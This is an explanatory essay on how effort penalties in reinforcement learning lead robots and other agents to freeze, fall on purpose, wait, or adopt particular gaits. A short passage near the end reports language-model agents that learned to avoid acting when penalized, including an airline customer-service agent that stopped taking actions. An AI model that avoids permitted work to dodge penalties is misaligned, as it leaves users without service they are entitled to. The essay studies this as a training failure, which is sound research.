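Mahankali and colleagues ran a finer sweep on a simulated Go1 quadruped whose task was to run straight ahead as fast as possible. The task reward was the robot's forward speed, reduced if it drifted or turned.

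| Penalty weight λ | Peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| 0.0002 | 1.49 |
| 0.0005 | 1.58 |
| 0.001 | 1.64 |
| 0.002 | 1.58 |
| 0.005 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.02 | 1.37 |

The smallest penalty cut the peak speed by 27%, but making the penalty 200 times larger lowered it by only another 0.18 m/s. A pure trade-off between speed and energy should give a steadier decline. Some of the loss probably came from plain training failing to find faster gaits. A method that adjusts the penalty's weight during training reached 2.86 m/s with the same energy term, so plain training had evidently missed faster gaits even with no penalty.

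None of these policies froze, although the average energy term ranged from about a tenth of the task reward to about ten times the task reward across the weights tested. The relative size of the two terms is a poor predictor of freezing. Mahankali and colleagues' energy term includes a large constant bonus, which increases its size but not the difference between running and standing.

### When moving costs more than the goal is worth

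The break-even argument also applies to tasks that give a reward only once, on completion. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated agents to cover three landmarks on a plane without colliding. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. Covering the landmarks earned 10 points, each move by an agent subtracted a fixed amount, and a collision ended the episode with a penalty. Rewards were not discounted.

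Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward also solves the original problem if the weight on movement is below

α/τ

and the collision penalty exceeds the goal reward. Here α is the goal reward and τ is the largest total movement cost that a successful policy incurs from any starting position. The central step of the proof is short. A policy that fails can never score above zero, because it earns no goal reward and pays for whatever it does. A policy that succeeds scores at least α minus the weight times τ, which is positive below the bound. Success therefore beats failure from every start.

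An episode lasted at most 25 steps, so the three agents could make at most 75 moves in total. Ni and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.12 per move, so a success that took all 75 moves would lose 9 of its 10 points and still earn 1. They then raised the weight to 1.2, which made the penalty for nine moves 10.8 points. With that weight, the agents earn more by staying still whenever success requires nine or more moves in total.

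Failures increased at the higher weight, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the movement penalty outweighed the goal reward. The training order supports this explanation. The agents had already learned to cover the landmarks in earlier stages, before movement was penalized, so they were not failing because they had never found the goal. However, the published failure rate combines collisions with incomplete coverage and does not measure how often the agents stood still.

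When the weight was too low, at 0.012, the agents reached the goal but did not reduce their number of moves. The bound is cautious because it is set for the start that requires the most effort. The proof assumes a system without random disturbances.

### Ending the episode early

So far, both policies have had episodes of the same length. If a fall ends the episode, a robot can also avoid effort by falling. Suppose the penalties exceed the task reward, so that every step nets −0.2. A robot that falls at step 20 scores −4, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps scores −200. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't change the order. With γ = 0.99, the scores are about −3.6 and −20.

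When a fall ends the episode, the sign of the reward matters. The robot receives no reward after it falls, so it gains by falling whenever it expects the rest of the episode to be worth less than zero. Adding 1 to the reward at every step can therefore reverse the choice between falling and staying up, though it doesn't change which of two full-length episodes scores higher.

Designers often end episodes early to deter unwanted behavior. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a robot to cross obstacles, resets the episode when a contact force on the torso exceeds 1 N, to discourage collisions and falls. Ending the episode deters the robot only if the remaining steps would have earned a positive total reward.

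The exponential tracking reward helps here because it is never negative. Rudin and colleagues also reward the robot for turning at the commanded rate, with half the weight of the speed term. A motionless robot told to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s earns the full turning reward, for a total of 0.518 before penalties. The robot therefore gains by staying upright unless the penalties exceed this amount.

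#### Survival bonuses

The simplest fix is a survival bonus. In the example above, a bonus of 0.3 per step raises the reward per step from −0.2 to +0.1, so falling at step 20 earns a total of 2, while lasting 1,000 steps earns 100. Mahankali and colleagues included their bonus of 200 for this reason.

Fu and colleagues set the bonus at 20 times the target speed and give no reason. The deduction for standing still is the same size, so a robot that stands without using power earns zero reward, the same as one that has fallen. Moving forward at any speed up to the target earns a positive reward if the robot does not use too much power.

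A larger bonus would give the robot a positive reward for standing still. Suppose the target speed is 1 m/s and the bonus is 50 instead of 20. Before the energy penalty, a standing robot would earn 30 points per step and a walking one 50. If neither ever fell, walking would still earn 20 points more per step, and the larger bonus would be harmless. But if the walking robot fell halfway through a 1,000-step episode on average, it would collect 25,000 points and the standing robot 30,000. With Fu and colleagues' bonus of 20, the same walking robot would score 10,000 and the standing robot zero.

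The side effect of a large bonus therefore depends on how risky walking is. It is strongest early in training, when the robot falls often, and on difficult ground. *Light-Loco-Parkour* reports that policies trained from scratch often stop short of stepping stones or balance beams rather than risk a fall. The paper lists no separate survival bonus among its positive reward terms, but it does list rewards for upright posture and exponential tracking, both of which a robot can earn after it has stopped. The remedy was an extra bonus whenever the forward speed was within a band around the commanded speed. Other teams reward progress towards a position, which was not possible here because the robot could not track its own position.

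Mahankali and colleagues put their bonus for staying up inside the energy term, which λ multiplies, so raising λ to discourage effort also raises the bonus. At λ = 0.005, which they found best for plain training on flat ground, a robot that exerted no torque would earn 0.79 per step from the energy term alone, compared with at most 1 for tracking the forward speed.

#### Penalties for falling

A designer can instead penalize falling. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) includes the number of early terminations among its reward terms, for both a quadruped and a humanoid. In the example with −0.2 per step, a robot that falls at step 20 avoids 980 further losses, so the penalty for falling has to exceed 196 points. With γ = 0.99, the discounted losses total only about 20, so a penalty just above 20 is enough.

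A penalty for falling is nearly equivalent to a survival bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 per step adds up to 20 points for a robot that never falls, and a robot that falls loses the 20 points it would still have earned. The equivalence holds if training treats running out of time differently from falling, which Rudin and colleagues do by adding the expected future reward when the time limit interrupts an episode. A large penalty for falling has the same drawback as a large bonus, because it makes every risky attempt at walking less rewarding than standing.

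#### Clipping negative totals to zero

Another repair sets the reward for a step to zero whenever the total is negative:

r = max(r_task − λ·c, 0)

If the total reward for each step cannot fall below zero, a robot never gains by falling. Rudin and colleagues' paper lists the reward terms without such a floor, but LeggedGym-Ex, a framework built on their released code, has an option to use only positive rewards. The option is on by default in the framework's settings page, *legged robot config*.

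Clipping negative rewards to zero removes the robot's incentive to fall, but it also hides how bad each step was. A step that would have scored −5 and one that would have scored −0.2 both count as zero, so a robot that thrashes about gets no credit for thrashing less. If every step ahead is also worth zero, the robot gains nothing by staying up either.

The floor also favours violent bursts of effort, which an effort penalty is supposed to prevent. Suppose the task reward is 0.5 per step, λ is 1, and the robot needs 10 units of effort over ten steps. Without clipping, the total reward is −5 however the robot spreads the effort. With clipping, using one unit at each step yields a total of zero, while using all ten in one step yields zero for that step and 0.5 for each of the other nine, or 4.5 in total.

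However, clipping negative rewards to zero reduces what a robot loses by trying to move. Suppose standing still earns 0.018 points per step and a clumsy first attempt at walking would score −0.2. Standing still earns more either way until the gait improves, but clipping shrinks the difference from 0.218 points per step to 0.018.

#### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if the penalties overwhelmed the task reward. They multiply the two parts:

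r = r_task·exp(0.02·r_aux)

The task reward is a sum of positive terms, and r_aux is the negative sum of the penalties. The factor multiplying the task reward is 1 with no penalties, 0.82 at r_aux = −10, and 0.37 at r_aux = −50. The total reward stays positive whatever the robot does, and for a given penalty it always increases with the task reward. Unlike a clipped reward, it also always increases when the penalties shrink.

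This arrangement removes the incentive to fall, but freezing can still win. Moving is better only if the gain in task reward outweighs the drop in the factor:

0.02·(extra penalty) < ln(r₁/r₀)

For the exponential tracking reward with the constant 0.25, the logarithm is v_cmd²/0.25. Freezing then earns the higher reward once the extra penalty exceeds 200·v_cmd². This threshold is 200 at a command of 1 m/s, 50 at 0.5 m/s and only 2 at 0.1 m/s, so slow commands are again the first to fail as the penalty grows.

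Under multiplication, the break-even point also depends on rewards the robot earns by standing still. If the task reward includes a turning term with half the weight of the speed term, a motionless robot told to go straight earns the full turning reward. At a command of 1 m/s, it earns 0.518 in total, while a perfect walker earns 1.5. The ratio of the walker's reward to the motionless robot's falls from 55 to 2.9, and the break-even penalty falls from 200 to 53. In the subtracted form, the turning term cancels.

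Multiplication also weakens the penalties while the robot is doing badly. If the task reward is 0.018, even the most violent movement can reduce the reward by no more than 0.018 points. Once the robot tracks its command well, the same penalty can remove almost a full point. This may help a robot learn the task before it learns to save effort, much as a schedule that raises λ during training would, but it barely restrains the robot's behaviour early in training.

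*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a task reward by an effort factor and enforces the task through early termination. The robot's centre of mass has to stay close to a moving reference path, which comes from a simple model of a body bouncing on a spring. The task reward is 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it, and the effort factor, between 0 and 1, favours low energy and torque. Leaving the range ends the episode, so a robot that stands still should soon fall behind the path and lose all further reward. This method requires the designer to supply the path.

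### Waiting until the last moment

A robot can also do nothing for most of an episode and still complete its task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) gave the ANYmal robot six seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away. The robot received the task reward only in the last second, and the reward was proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d was its distance from the target. Penalties on torque, joint acceleration, collisions, abrupt actions and foot acceleration applied throughout the episode.

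They chose this design because a reward for being close at every step favours getting there as fast as possible. The best policy then resembles a "bang-bang" solution from control theory, which applies full power in one direction and then the other. Rewarding the robot only at the end lets it choose its own pace and route. In simulation, the new policy crossed gaps of up to 1.2 m with at least 95% success, compared with 0.15 m for a policy trained to track a speed.

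The robot learned to wait and then sprint to the target. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and discounting makes later penalties count for less. Waiting therefore lowers the total penalty, while the reward for arriving is the same whether the robot sets off at once or near the end.

The effect is large at ordinary settings. Rudin and colleagues' earlier work used 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99. At those values, if each step of a two-second walk carries a penalty 1 point larger than standing, the walk adds a discounted penalty of 63.4 points when the robot leaves immediately and 14.0 when it waits three seconds. A one-second sprint that begins after four seconds adds a smaller discounted penalty than the immediate walk, even if its added penalty per step is up to 12 times as large. Before discounting, the sprint's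 total added penalty can be up to six times the walk's.

Discounting also shrinks the reward for arriving. At the start of the episode, a reward five seconds away is worth only 8% of its full value, while the effort of the first few steps counts almost in full. With strong penalties, starting early may therefore score less than never moving, even when starting late scores more. A discount factor of 0.999 would cut the saving from a three-second wait from 78% to 14%. A factor of 1 would remove it, but Rudin and colleagues say that their training algorithm needs a value below 1 for stability.

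They instead added a penalty for stalling. The term equals −1 whenever the robot is moving slower than 0.1 m/s and more than 0.5 m from the target, and zero otherwise. The robot can still use the full time to walk slowly, or wait once it has arrived, without being penalized. It could in principle also avoid the penalty by creeping at just over 0.1 m/s before sprinting, so the term discourages waiting but doesn't correct the discount that causes it.

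A reward window that was too short created a related problem. The robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the episode ended before the robot could crash, but a real one would have crashed. Rudin and colleagues set the window to one second, which was long enough to force the robot to stop at the target in a stable position.

They argue that with this reward the penalties no longer compete with the task, because the robot can choose whichever way of reaching the target incurs the smallest penalty. That is true only while this penalty is smaller than the reward gained by arriving. A robot that never moves earns half the maximum reward when its target is 1 m away, and about 4% when it is 5 m away. The break-even comparison still applies, but to the whole trip instead of a single step.

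*Agile But Safe* (2024), which trains fast running without collisions, keeps the end-of-episode reward, with weights of 60, 60 and 30 for reaching the goal with the right position and heading. To discourage idleness, it adds a stalling penalty with a weight of 20 and a bonus for agile motion with a weight of 10. The stated aim is for the robot to reach the goal as fast as possible. The added terms therefore push the robot to hurry, whereas Rudin and colleagues had wanted to leave that choice to the robot.

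## When training gets stuck at standing still

A robot can settle into standing still even when λ is far below the break-even weight and walking would earn more. Training can compare only the movements the robot has tried, and its early movements are clumsy. They use effort immediately and rarely earn any task reward, so each update makes the actions smaller. With smaller actions, the robot explores less, until it no longer tries anything that could earn the reward.

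### How the actions shrink

A policy usually explores by adding random noise to the action it prefers. If the preferred action is μ and the noise has standard deviation σ, a penalty on squared action averages

λ·(μ² + σ²)

per step, so noise costs as much as deliberate movement of the same size. When no episode in a batch earns the task reward, only the penalty separates the better episodes from the worse ones. The update then moves μ towards zero, and algorithms that also learn σ shrink it for the same reason.

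Suppose the robot runs 20 episodes between updates, and each has a 2% chance of reaching the task reward. About 67% of the batches contain no success, and those updates only shrink the actions. If the smaller actions cut the chance to 0.5%, the share of batches with no success rises to about 90%. A single success can produce a large update back toward bigger actions, because the task reward is usually much larger than the effort penalty. Two runs with identical settings can therefore end differently, depending on whether the first few successes come before the actions have shrunk too far.

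Even a reward that pays at every step can leave a robot in this trap. Under the exponential tracking reward, exp(−(v − v_cmd)²/0.25), the first bit of speed from a standstill raises the reward at a rate of

8·v_cmd·exp(−4·v_cmd²)

per m/s. If the effort penalty is proportional to speed and rises faster than this, standing is a local optimum. The table compares that limit with the penalty above which standing really does earn the most, allowing for a robot that walks somewhat slower than commanded.

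| Commanded speed (m/s) | Standing is a local optimum above (penalty per m/s) | Standing earns the most above (penalty per m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.000002 | 0.51 |

At a command of 1 m/s, any penalty between 0.15 and 1.05 per m/s leaves walking better than standing still, but the first small increase in speed from a standstill lowers the total reward. At 2 m/s, almost any penalty has this effect on the first increase, because a robot creeping forward is still so far from its target speed that the speed reward barely changes. At 0.5 m/s the two limits are nearly equal, which is a reason to begin training with slow commands. The calculation leaves out the effort of lifting the legs, which would make it harder to start moving. It also leaves out exploration noise, which lets the robot sample speeds faster than its current one. With the linear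 speed reward that Agarwal and colleagues used, both limits equal 1 per m/s at every command, so this version of the trap doesn't arise.

### The continuous mountain car

In the best-known example of the trap, a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Full throttle changes its speed by 0.0015 per step, but the slope can pull it back by 0.0025, so it cannot drive straight up. It has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the current version of the task, the action a lies between −1 and 1, and each step subtracts 0.1·a² from the reward. Reaching the goal adds 100, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps.

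A parked car scores zero, while a car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle scores 90. Parking is still a local optimum, because a car that pushes too weakly cannot reach the goal in 999 steps, however well it times its pushes, and each push adds to the penalty.

A car that chooses its actions uniformly at random has an average a² of 1/3. A failed episode therefore costs

999 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 33 points

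If a successful episode takes about as long as a failed one, random driving scores better than parking only when at least one episode in three succeeds. If success comes halfway through the episode on average, the required success rate falls to about 29%. Random driving is a poor way to build up the swing because independent pushes mostly cancel each other out.

Discounting leaves little reward for late successes. With γ = 0.99, a car that drives at random and reaches the goal at step 342 earns a discounted reward of about 3.2 points, which equals its discounted effort penalty. If it always took longer than that, it would score less than a parked car even if it reached the goal every time.

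Gym's original documentation page for the task, *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that it is "better not to move" and will then never find the target. The page also notes that most published versions of the task instead reward reaching the target as fast as possible.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains two neural networks together. The critic predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state, and the actor chooses the action. Training adjusts the actor toward actions for which the critic predicts a higher return. Colas and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method and stopped a DDPG trial if the car had not reached the goal within 50,000 steps, or about 50 full episodes. The car reached the goal at least once in only 22% of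 the trials with noise added to the actions, and in 42% of those with noise added to the actor's parameters.

For comparison, Colas and colleagues tested a search method that ignores the reward. It tries a few random policies, picks arbitrary outcomes as targets (such as a position to reach or an amount of energy to spend), and then makes random changes to whichever stored policy came closest to each target. This method first reached the goal after about 3,800 steps on average, or roughly four full episodes, and always in fewer than 50,000. It often succeeded while still trying its first random policies. They conclude that the task is easy for an algorithm that isn't misled by the reward.

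However, the comparison changes more than the use of the reward. A randomly chosen policy responds consistently to the car's position and speed throughout an episode, so its pushes can add up, while noise that varies during the episode partly cancels out. A control run of DDPG's actor with learning switched off would have shown how many of the failures came from the updates and how many from weak exploration. Noise that began at twice the usual strength and then faded to zero worked significantly better than constant noise, which does suggest a race at the start of training.

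The best policies for this reward are also close to failure. The score rises as the car pushes less hard, then drops suddenly when the car no longer reaches the top, which Colas and colleagues describe as a cliff. An update that makes the actions slightly too small can lose the whole 100 points, and after that, shrinking the actions further continues to reduce the penalty.

#### When finding the reward isn't enough

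Colas and colleagues also gave DDPG the experience that their reward-blind search had collected, including episodes that reached the goal. This improved its results on the mountain car only slightly. *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) offers a possible explanation, based on an even simpler task with no effort penalty. In this task, an agent starts at the left end of a line and gets a reward as soon as it takes any step to the left, however small.

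DDPG failed in about 1% of 10,000 training runs, even though one action in ten was completely random and the agent kept finding the reward. Training always succeeded when the agent found the reward within its first 50 steps, but only 87% of runs succeeded when it had not found the reward in the first 1,600. In the failed runs, the actor had drifted to moving right at full speed before the agent found any reward.

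Once the actor has drifted that far, the critic learns that only a step straight into the goal is worth anything, since the actor would follow any other step by moving right again. The predicted return is flat near the actor's chosen action, so the actor receives no signal to change. Matheron and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's behaviour with the optimal policy after 20,000 steps, and the stuck runs stayed stuck even though all the new experience came from that policy. Soft actor-critic, whose policy stays random and so gives weight to actions near its preferred one, quickly solved the task.

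An effort penalty should make this trap harder to leave. If a car parked at the bottom of the valley makes one push of size a and then stops pushing, it incurs a penalty of 0.1·a² and never reaches the goal. An accurate critic for the parked policy therefore predicts a return that peaks at a = 0, rather than a flat one, and the actor moves back towards zero after any deviation. Recorded successes help only if the algorithm can learn the value of a whole series of pushes that its current policy would not make.

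### A quadruped that learned only to stand

Yang and colleagues, whose formula for motor heat appears above, saw the same behaviour in a simulated walking robot. In their main design, a learned policy chooses only the rhythm of the gait (how often to step, how long each foot stays in the air and how the legs alternate), and a conventional model-based controller calculates the motor commands. This robot learned to walk, trot and run. For comparison, they also trained an end-to-end policy, in which a single network sets the target joint positions directly, and it learned to stand for the whole episode.

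They had already cut the energy penalty's weight for this policy from 0.37 to 0.037 because of a problem with a third design, which had a built-in cyclic leg motion. That design used so much energy early in training that its reward was mostly negative at the original weight, and it learned to end episodes early. With the lower weight it moved forward, but on three legs.

The published reward is enough to show that standing was not the best the robot could do. Each step earns a survival bonus of 3, minus the squared speed error as a fraction of the commanded speed, minus the energy weight times the cost of transport. A standing robot has a relative error of 1, so it earns at most 2 points per step. The two-part controller had an average tracking error of 0.0083 and a cost of transport of 0.84. With the lower weight this would earn about

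3 − 0.0083 − 0.037 × 0.84 ≈ 2.96

points per step, and with the original weight about 2.68.

The end-to-end policy's reward also included penalties for tilting and for departing from a body height of 26 cm. The walking robot would have lost its lead of 0.96 points only if it had kept its body about 7 cm too high or too low, or leaned by about 18 degrees. The two-part controller holds the body upright at the same target height, so it almost certainly kept most of its lead. The robot could therefore have earned more by walking, but this doesn't quite show that the end-to-end network could have produced that gait, since the model-based controller performs calculations that a small network might not be able to copy.

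The energy penalty probably did little to keep this robot standing. At the lower weight, efficient walking loses only 0.03 points per step to energy and gains almost a full point from speed. A fall loses far more points. Standing for a 400-step episode earns up to 800 points, and a robot walking at 2.96 points per step needs about 270 steps to match that. Any policy that falls in the first two-thirds of the episode therefore scores less than one that stands, and setting the energy weight to zero would hardly change the number of steps needed.

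The posture penalties may have added to the problem. Yang and colleagues introduced them because the end-to-end policy had trouble balancing and often walked forward in an unstable, tilted pose. A 20-degree lean subtracts about 1.2 points per step, more than the robot can gain by walking at the right speed. The penalties made standing still score higher than the clumsy walking a robot has to go through before it can walk well.

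Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a rugged optimization problem with poor local optima. They used CMA-ES instead of a policy-gradient method. In each round, CMA-ES tries 32 variations of the network and moves towards the ones with the best total scores. So a search over whole policies, like an algorithm that adds noise to individual actions, can settle on standing if every nearby walking policy falls too soon.

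### Charging only for large actions

Leaving small actions unpenalized is one way to keep a penalty from shrinking every action to zero. Brito and McNamee (2025) did this in *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* after a simulated humanoid became what they call "dead". With an ordinary quadratic penalty on its actions, their overall size had decayed towards zero during training.

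They could not simply remove the cost. Their method adds a second controller that corrects the policy's actions when the motors change, and this controller needs room to adjust them. Without any cost, the humanoid's actions often sat at their upper or lower limits. Brito and McNamee therefore penalized only the part of each action that exceeds a threshold c:

λ·Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − c)²

They set c = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, with actions limited to the range from −2 to 2. The penalty is then 0 for an action of 0.5, 0.05 for an action of 1 and 0.45 for an action of 2. An ordinary quadratic penalty with the same λ would be 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 for those actions. The policy they trained with the threshold produced smooth actions that stayed away from the limits.

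Inside the free range, the penalty has no slope, so it cannot push the actions towards zero. If the robot can find the task reward with actions in that range, it can explore without penalty. In the mountain car task, keeping the penalty weight at 0.1 and adding a threshold of 0.5 would cut the average penalty for a failed random episode from 33 points to about 4. Random driving would then beat parking if one episode in 24 succeeded, instead of one in three. Half throttle, always applied in the direction of travel, is also enough to reach the goal, so a policy can succeed without any penalty.

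The threshold removes part of the benefit of an effort penalty. An action of 0.5 is penalized no more than one of 0.1, and the robot can jitter between −0.5 and 0.5 without penalty. The method is therefore better for keeping actions away from their limits than for saving energy. If the threshold is too low, useful movements would still be penalized, and the robot could again learn to stand still.

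The evidence for the repair is weak. Brito and McNamee show that actions decay under the quadratic penalty and are smooth under the thresholded one, but they do not give the weight of the quadratic penalty or score a moving humanoid under it. If that weight was above the break-even point, the motionless humanoid had found the best policy and the problem was in the reward. The threshold could help in either case, because it reduces the penalty for moderate movement and makes such movement easier to find.

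### The same costs, two different policies

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) gives clearer evidence of a search failure. The paper simulates a mobile sensor looking for the source of a contaminant that drifts and spreads through a square area. The sensor can take up to four measurements and can stop before any of them. Its reward is the information it gains about the source's location, minus 0.5 for each measurement. Stopping corresponds to standing still because it avoids all further penalties.

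Cheng and Huan trained policies for this reward in two ways. Ordinary training let the policy stop whenever it predicted that another measurement wouldn't be worthwhile. A curriculum instead overrode nearly all decisions to stop at first, then gradually allowed more of them, until it allowed almost all in the last 30 rounds of training. Ordinary training produced a policy that stopped after about 2.4 measurements on average, while the curriculum produced one that took slightly more than three and earned a substantially higher average reward.

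In one example, both policies started from the same place and searched for the same source. The policy from ordinary training stopped after two measurements. It gained 0.436 units of information and incurred a penalty of 1.0, for a total of −0.564. The policy from the curriculum moved the sensor differently and took three measurements, gaining 3.698 with a penalty of 1.5, for a total of 2.198. A single episode could be luck, so the conclusion depends on the averages. The policy that measured more received more reward under the same penalties, so ordinary training had missed a better policy.

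Cheng and Huan trace the failure to a loop much like the one that shrinks a robot's actions. Early in training, the policy moves the sensor badly and gains little information, so it underestimates what further measurements are worth. It then stops sooner, so it never practises the later moves that would have shown their value. The curriculum breaks the loop by making the policy keep measuring before it can do so well. When the curriculum raised the probability of obeying a stop too quickly, training again became unstable or ended with a poorer policy.

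The gap depended on the size of the measurement penalty. With no penalty, both methods learned to take all four measurements. At a penalty of 0.8, they stopped at different points but earned similar rewards, so neither policy was clearly a failure. A separate test penalized the distance the sensor moved, which is closer to an effort penalty on a robot. The two methods reached similar results in that test too.

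Stopping early is sometimes the right choice. Cheng and Huan calculated the best policy for a simpler problem, again with a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, and it stopped after one measurement. Its average return was 1.703, compared with 1.547 for stopping after two.

Language-model agents can also learn to do nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. When they penalized steps that produced errors and gave no reward for a finished proof, success fell to zero in all three training runs. The reward was at fault because a model that attempts nothing avoids every penalty and has nothing else to gain. When Li and Shi added a credit for desirable steps, two runs still collapsed, but the third reached a success rate of 100%. All three runs used the same reward, so the two that collapsed probably missed a better policy.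 In their main experiments, combining a reward for completing the task with penalties for particular bad actions reduced those actions without making the agent passive. On a simulated airline customer-service task, however, penalties for breaking general rules that had little to do with success soon led the agent to avoid acting.

### Scoring a policy that moves

Scoring a moving policy with the full reward, as described earlier, can show that training missed something better than standing still. The moving policy can be one trained without the penalty, a conventional controller, or the result of a run with the same settings that happened to learn to move. The designer should test the moving and still policies with the same starting positions, commands and rules for ending an episode, and the average score must include the episodes in which the moving robot falls.

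Recording the total task reward T, including any survival bonus, separately from the total effort C lets you compute the score, T − λ·C, at any penalty weight λ from a single set of runs. The same totals also give the break-even weight.

The totals must use the same discount factor as training. Without discounting, a mountain car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle has T = 100 and C = 100, so it ties with a parked car at λ = 1. With γ = 0.99, T falls to 37.0 and C to 63.4, and the tie moves to λ = 0.58. The task's actual weight is 0.1, so a parked car is a search failure by either calculation. But at a weight of 0.8, this policy scores above zero without discounting and below zero on the discounted return that training maximises, so a reader using the undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that training had missed a better policy.

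Exploration noise can also change whether walking or standing earns the higher return. Policy-gradient training maximises the return of the policy with its noise included, and a robot that walks well without noise may fall when noise is added to its joint commands. The designer can check for this by scoring both policies with and without the noise used in training. If walking scores higher only without noise, then standing is the better policy under the training objective at that noise level, and reducing the noise may help more than reducing λ.

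When the moving policy comes from a different kind of controller, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the designer can train the robot's own network to imitate it and score the copy. If the copy scores higher than standing still, the network can produce a better policy, and ordinary training can continue from the copy under the full reward. If the robot keeps walking, it only needed a better starting point. If it drifts back to standing, the updates are leading it away from a better policy, and the designer should check the noise, the size of the updates and the critic's predictions.

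A moving policy may score lower than standing still because it wastes effort, so even many such results can't prove that the reward is at fault. Policies trained with weaker penalties are worth trying next because they have already learned to save some effort.

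## Low-effort gaits, natural and unnatural

Once a robot has learned to move, an effort penalty also influences how it moves. Such penalties have led one four-legged robot to walk, trot or bounce depending on its speed, much as a sheep does, and another to drag two of its legs.

### Three gaits from one reward

The best evidence that an effort penalty can produce natural movement comes from Fu and colleagues. Their reward for the A1 has terms for speed, survival and mechanical power, but none for foot height, step timing or posture. They trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, and each policy developed a different gait. The table gives the energy used per metre in simulation, alongside the figure for a conventional model-based controller using the same gait.

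| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Learned policy | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

In the walk, the feet land one at a time, in the order right front, left rear, left front, right rear. In the trot, diagonally opposite feet land together. In the bounce, all four land at about the same time, and the robot spends roughly half of each cycle in the air. The feet landed in the same order on the real robot.

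The savings are partly due to a weak baseline, because the model-based controller did not choose the motion of its swinging legs to save energy. But Fu and colleagues also ran that controller with all three gaits over a range of speeds, which provides an independent check on the learned policies. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting around 0.9 m/s and bouncing at high speeds. The learned policies had settled on the same choices without being told to.

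To compare the robot with animals, Fu and colleagues used the Froude number,

F = v²/(g·h)

where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the hip. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's three gaits had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110. The corresponding values for sheep, taken at the boundaries between gaits, are 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10, and for horses 0.07, 0.61 and 1.70.

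The match with sheep is weaker evidence than it looks because the Froude number depends only on speed and leg length, and the researchers chose the speeds. A robot with a hip height of about 0.27 m moving at 0.914 m/s has a Froude number of 0.316 whether it trots or hops. The useful finding is that the robot trots at that speed, as a sheep would. Three policies are too few to show at what speeds it would change gaits.

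The robot also went through a phase of standing still. Around epoch 500 of 15,000, it had learned to stand using very little energy, and it started to move forward only later. The speed reward probably helped it start moving, because the reward is linear and so rises at its full rate from the first small increase in speed. The researchers also kept the standard deviation of the exploration noise from falling below 0.2, so the energy penalty could not eliminate exploration. They did not test the effect of either the linear reward or the minimum noise level.

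### One policy for all speeds

When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on all speeds at once, it learned only to walk and trot, and it wasted energy by trotting at high speeds. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning several gaits together. To address it, they made the new policy copy the three specialists at first, then gradually removed the copying.

Liang and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. Power varies greatly with speed, so a fixed penalty weight suits only a narrow range of speeds. They replaced the penalty with a reward that depends on energy per distance:

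exp(−P/(1000·|v| + 500·|ω_z|))

P is the sum of the absolute power at each joint, v is the robot's actual forward speed and ω_z is its turning rate. With this term, one training run produced a policy that changed gait by itself on a real Go1. The feet landed one at a time up to about 0.4 m/s and in diagonal pairs above that. The robot trotted from 1.1 m/s, and from 1.7 m/s the trot included moments with all four feet in the air.

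The robot's behaviour still depended on the weight of the energy term. At a weight of 0, it bounced on all four legs at every speed. A weight of 1 produced the four gaits. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s. Liang and colleagues also had to keep penalties on collisions, extreme joint angles and rapid changes of action, because the energy term alone did not produce acceptable behaviour on the Go1.

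### Terrain, falls and joint limits

*DeepTransition* (2023) proposes that avoiding falls is a more important reason for changing gait than saving energy. On flat ground, its quadruped robots used less energy and became less likely to fall when they switched from walking to trotting. On ground with gaps, they switched from trotting to pronking, in which all four legs push off together. A lower risk of falling was the only benefit that appeared on both kinds of ground.

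Fu and colleagues' experiments cannot separate these explanations, because their reward includes a survival bonus and their episodes end when the robot tips too far. They do show that an energy penalty alone is not enough to produce natural gaits. With the penalty and perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The natural gaits appeared only when the researchers trained the robot on slightly uneven ground. Without the penalty, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency.

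On flat ground a foot can skim just above the floor, and lifting it higher only uses more energy. On bumpy ground a low foot can catch and make the robot fall, so the survival bonus can outweigh the energy spent on lifting the foot higher. Fu and colleagues used uneven ground in place of the usual reward for foot height, and report that this made the robot lift its feet higher.

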